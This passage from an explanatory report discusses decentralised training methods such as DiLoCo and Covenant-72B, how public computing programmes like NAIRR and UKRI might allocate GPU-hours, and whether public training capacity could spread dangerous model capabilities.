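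Rao trained versions of GPT-2, with under a billion weights, on four GPUs at a time. In most of the tests, two GPUs were at one site and two at another, and messages between the sites took 20 to 103 milliseconds. The method that worked best with these delays split the model into consecutive blocks of layers and gave each site one block, so that only the results at the boundary had to be sent between sites. But when a model fit on the GPUs of one machine, simpler methods on that machine were faster, so adding distant GPUs can slow the training of a small model.

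Pooling computers is difficult because their chips have to communicate so often. In the simplest form of training on many chips, each chip processes different text and computes a gradient, and the chips average their gradients before each step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at four bytes per number, that means exchanging about 40 gigabytes per step. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than five minutes, while computing the step might take seconds.

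In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo that avoids most of this traffic. Each of $K$ sites takes a full copy of the model and trains it separately for perhaps 100 or 500 steps. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved from the common starting point $\theta$, and apply the average movement:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\theta_k - \theta)$$

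Here $\theta_k$ is the copy at site $k$. If $\gamma$ is 1, the new model is the average of the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous round's change to the model. Every site then starts the next round from $\theta_{\text{new}}$. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 100, and compressing each number from four bytes to one cuts it by another factor of four.

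### The largest runs over the internet

In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used that 400-fold reduction to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines on three continents worked at once. Training ran at 96% of the speed it would have reached without communication between machines when they were all in the United States, and at 83% when they were spread around the world.

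Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was much larger, with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. Participants trained for about 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged compressed updates for about 70 seconds, so the exchanges took only 5 or 6% of their time. By the cost formula, the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times as much as Run A but about a thousandth as much as Run B.

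Covenant's developers described it as the largest run of this kind so far. The company Nous Research began a more ambitious run in May 2025, to train a model with 40 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. That would take ten times as much computing as Covenant, so if the developers were right, the Nous run can't have been close to finished when they made the claim.

Besides losing time, sites that train separately let their copies of the model drift apart, and the average of several diverging copies can learn less from each token than a single model would. Longer gaps between exchanges reduce network traffic more but allow more drift.

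People also cannot take part with an ordinary computer, because every site needs a full copy of the model. A model with 72 billion weights needs about 720 gigabytes for the weights and the optimiser's two running averages, which would fill the memory of nine H100s. The method is better suited to linking university clusters. If NAIRR's five newest systems trained one model together at 83% efficiency, they could complete Run A in five days, compared with nine on Vista alone. But five centres would have to reserve all their chips for the same week, which would make the allocation problem harder.

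### Many small projects or a few large ones

UKRI's 8 million GPU-hours for science could supply 800 Gateway awards, eight of the largest awards, or most of one project like Olmo 3. People disagree about which is the best use of public money.

NAIRR mostly takes the first approach. It promises equitable access to universities and non-profits of any size or type, and by September 2026 it had connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing and other resources. The NSF says the operations centre will also work with a new programme of state and regional hubs. The argument for spreading computing time widely is that demand comes from many fields. A study by the consultancy Technopolis, described by Salmon, found that references to AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, and concluded that future demand would be "distributed, not concentrated". Few of those researchers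 need to pretrain a model, since most could do their work by running or adapting a released one.

If every award is too small for pretraining, public computing helps universities make better use of companies' models but leaves them just as dependent on the companies that release them. In Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), Klyman, Bao and colleagues argue that governments should keep investing so that academics can take part in frontier research.

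Switzerland has put some money into large shared models, and so has the NSF, through its award to Ai2. A fully open model can serve thousands of researchers who never use the supercomputer. But a funder that backs one large project may back the wrong one. Apertus scored below the much cheaper Olmo 3 on Ai2's tests, although Apertus's developers had other aims too. A shared model also goes out of date quickly, so the funder has to be willing to pay for the next one.

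Besiroglu and colleagues would choose projects that companies are likely to neglect. They would favour risky ideas, research that examines large models or makes them safer, and open models for areas with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases and less common languages. This seems the best of the three guides to which pretraining runs deserve public support. Companies already produce plenty of general assistants but have little reason to train altered copies of a model for outside auditors.

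Such work can fit within a public computing award. By the cost formula, each of the models O'Brien and colleagues used to test the removal of hazardous biology would take about 18,500 GPU-hours. An audit with 18 models of that size would need about 330,000 GPU-hours, a third of the largest British award. The call's scientific priorities might have excluded such an audit. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, already uses Isambard-AI for work that includes large-scale training, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants*.

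### Whether public computing spreads dangerous abilities

More public training capacity could also help people build dangerous models. NAIRR requires its users to publish their results, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded its weights. To address this concern, Besiroglu and colleagues say governments should pair any increase in academic computing with work to reduce risks.

For general language models, the reply is that today's awards are too small to add much risk. A million GPU-hours at 35% utilisation provides 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which anyone can already download. An academic team with less computing power and experience than Moonshot is unlikely to produce a more dangerous model. Public programmes also review applicants, so they can refuse a project or ask the team to filter out hazardous text before training. Training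 runs that are open to participants over the internet, like Covenant's, have no equivalent check on who takes part.

This reply is weaker for specialised models. A model trained on biological data might be dangerous after far less computing than a general assistant needs, and engineering biology was a priority in UKRI's largest call. A rule that all results must be open suits such projects poorly, and funders could reasonably let reviewers restrict the release of the weights. The reply will also weaken as public machines grow. A single gigafactory could train a model of Kimi K2.5's size in about two days, so whoever allocates its time would need to assess risks that a reviewer of 10,000-hour awards can mostly ignore.
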